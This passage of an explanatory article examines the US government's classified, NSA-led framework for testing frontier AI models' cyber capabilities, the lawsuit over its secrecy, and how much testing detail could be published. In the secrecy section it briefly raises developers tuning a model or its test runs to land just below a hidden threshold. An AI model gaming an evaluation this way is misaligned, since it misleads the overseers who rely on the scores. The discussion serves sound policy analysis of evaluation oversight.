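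They had to develop a classified process for testing models' advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects sensitive government networks, makes that decision after consulting other officials.

They also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether its model is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The order doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

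A White House official told reporters that the framework was complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The statement doesn't establish that the tests were ready. The threshold is also classified, and officials share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

People briefed on the framework described some of its contents to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open models, so it would not have applied to Kimi K3. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to their final form as possible, which makes the results more relevant to the released model but leaves less time to act on them.

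The non-profit Protect Democracy sued on September 1 to obtain the framework's text. Its account of the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), supports rigorous testing but objects that the administration hasn't explained how it will decide which models to approve. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government then declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement between the two sides.

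The government had to list the records it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes 28 messages to AI companies about partners cleared for early access to a covered model, and a seven-page framework dated July 31. The earliest message dates from June 25, five weeks before the framework. Officials therefore seem to have treated at least one model as covered before they finished writing the rules. The list doesn't show whether a benchmark score led to that decision.

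The public now knows more about the NSA's role in the process than about its tests. In August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the agency was taking a key role but that its deputy director would not say which companies were participating. In December, VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the arrangement in some ways resembled a secret regulatory regime. The Center for American Progress calls the framework voluntary "in name only" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. If the critics are right, an unpublished score could delay a product, and no one outside the process could examine the evidence.

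### How much needs to be secret?

The case for secrecy is strongest for the tasks. Publishing them risks contamination, and a test of the attacks that most worry a government may have to include flaws or methods that only the government knows. Revealing those flaws or methods would help attackers directly.

Secrecy about the threshold is harder to judge. If developers knew the exact threshold, they could adjust a model, or the way they run the tests, to score just below it. But secrecy also keeps them from telling early on whether to expect a review, and the people best placed to question a result may not be allowed to see it. One critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* points out that most staff at AI companies don't have security clearances.

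Very little of this justifies hiding how well the process works. Testers could publish the number of tasks, the token budget, the number of attempts, the uncertainty and the share of faulty tasks without revealing the tasks themselves. These details matter because even competent testers make mistakes. Outside teams found the broken tasks in InterCode's CTF set, and AISI found severe errors in its own set-up in 2024. A classified benchmark is likely to contain similar errors, and far fewer people are looking for them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues on similar grounds for relying on verifiable evidence rather than trust in institutions.

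The same problem arises when a company grades its own model. OpenAI built Astra, tested it, interpreted the results and decided that the safeguards were good enough. Astra's Critical rating is fairly believable because it led to delays and restrictions, although it also advertised the model's capabilities. A finding that a model is *not* Critical deserves more outside scrutiny, since the company benefits from it and a weak test would produce the same result. OpenAI has allowed some scrutiny of this kind. It earlier gave CAISI and AISI access to its specialised model GPT-5.4-Cyber to test its capabilities and safeguards.

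The Kimi K3 assessment is a workable compromise between secrecy and openness because the institutes withheld their private tests but published scores, limits and caveats. If even those details are too sensitive to publish, a government could let reviewers who have security clearances but work outside the agency running the tests inspect the tasks and logs. No public information shows whether the NSA's process includes such reviewers.
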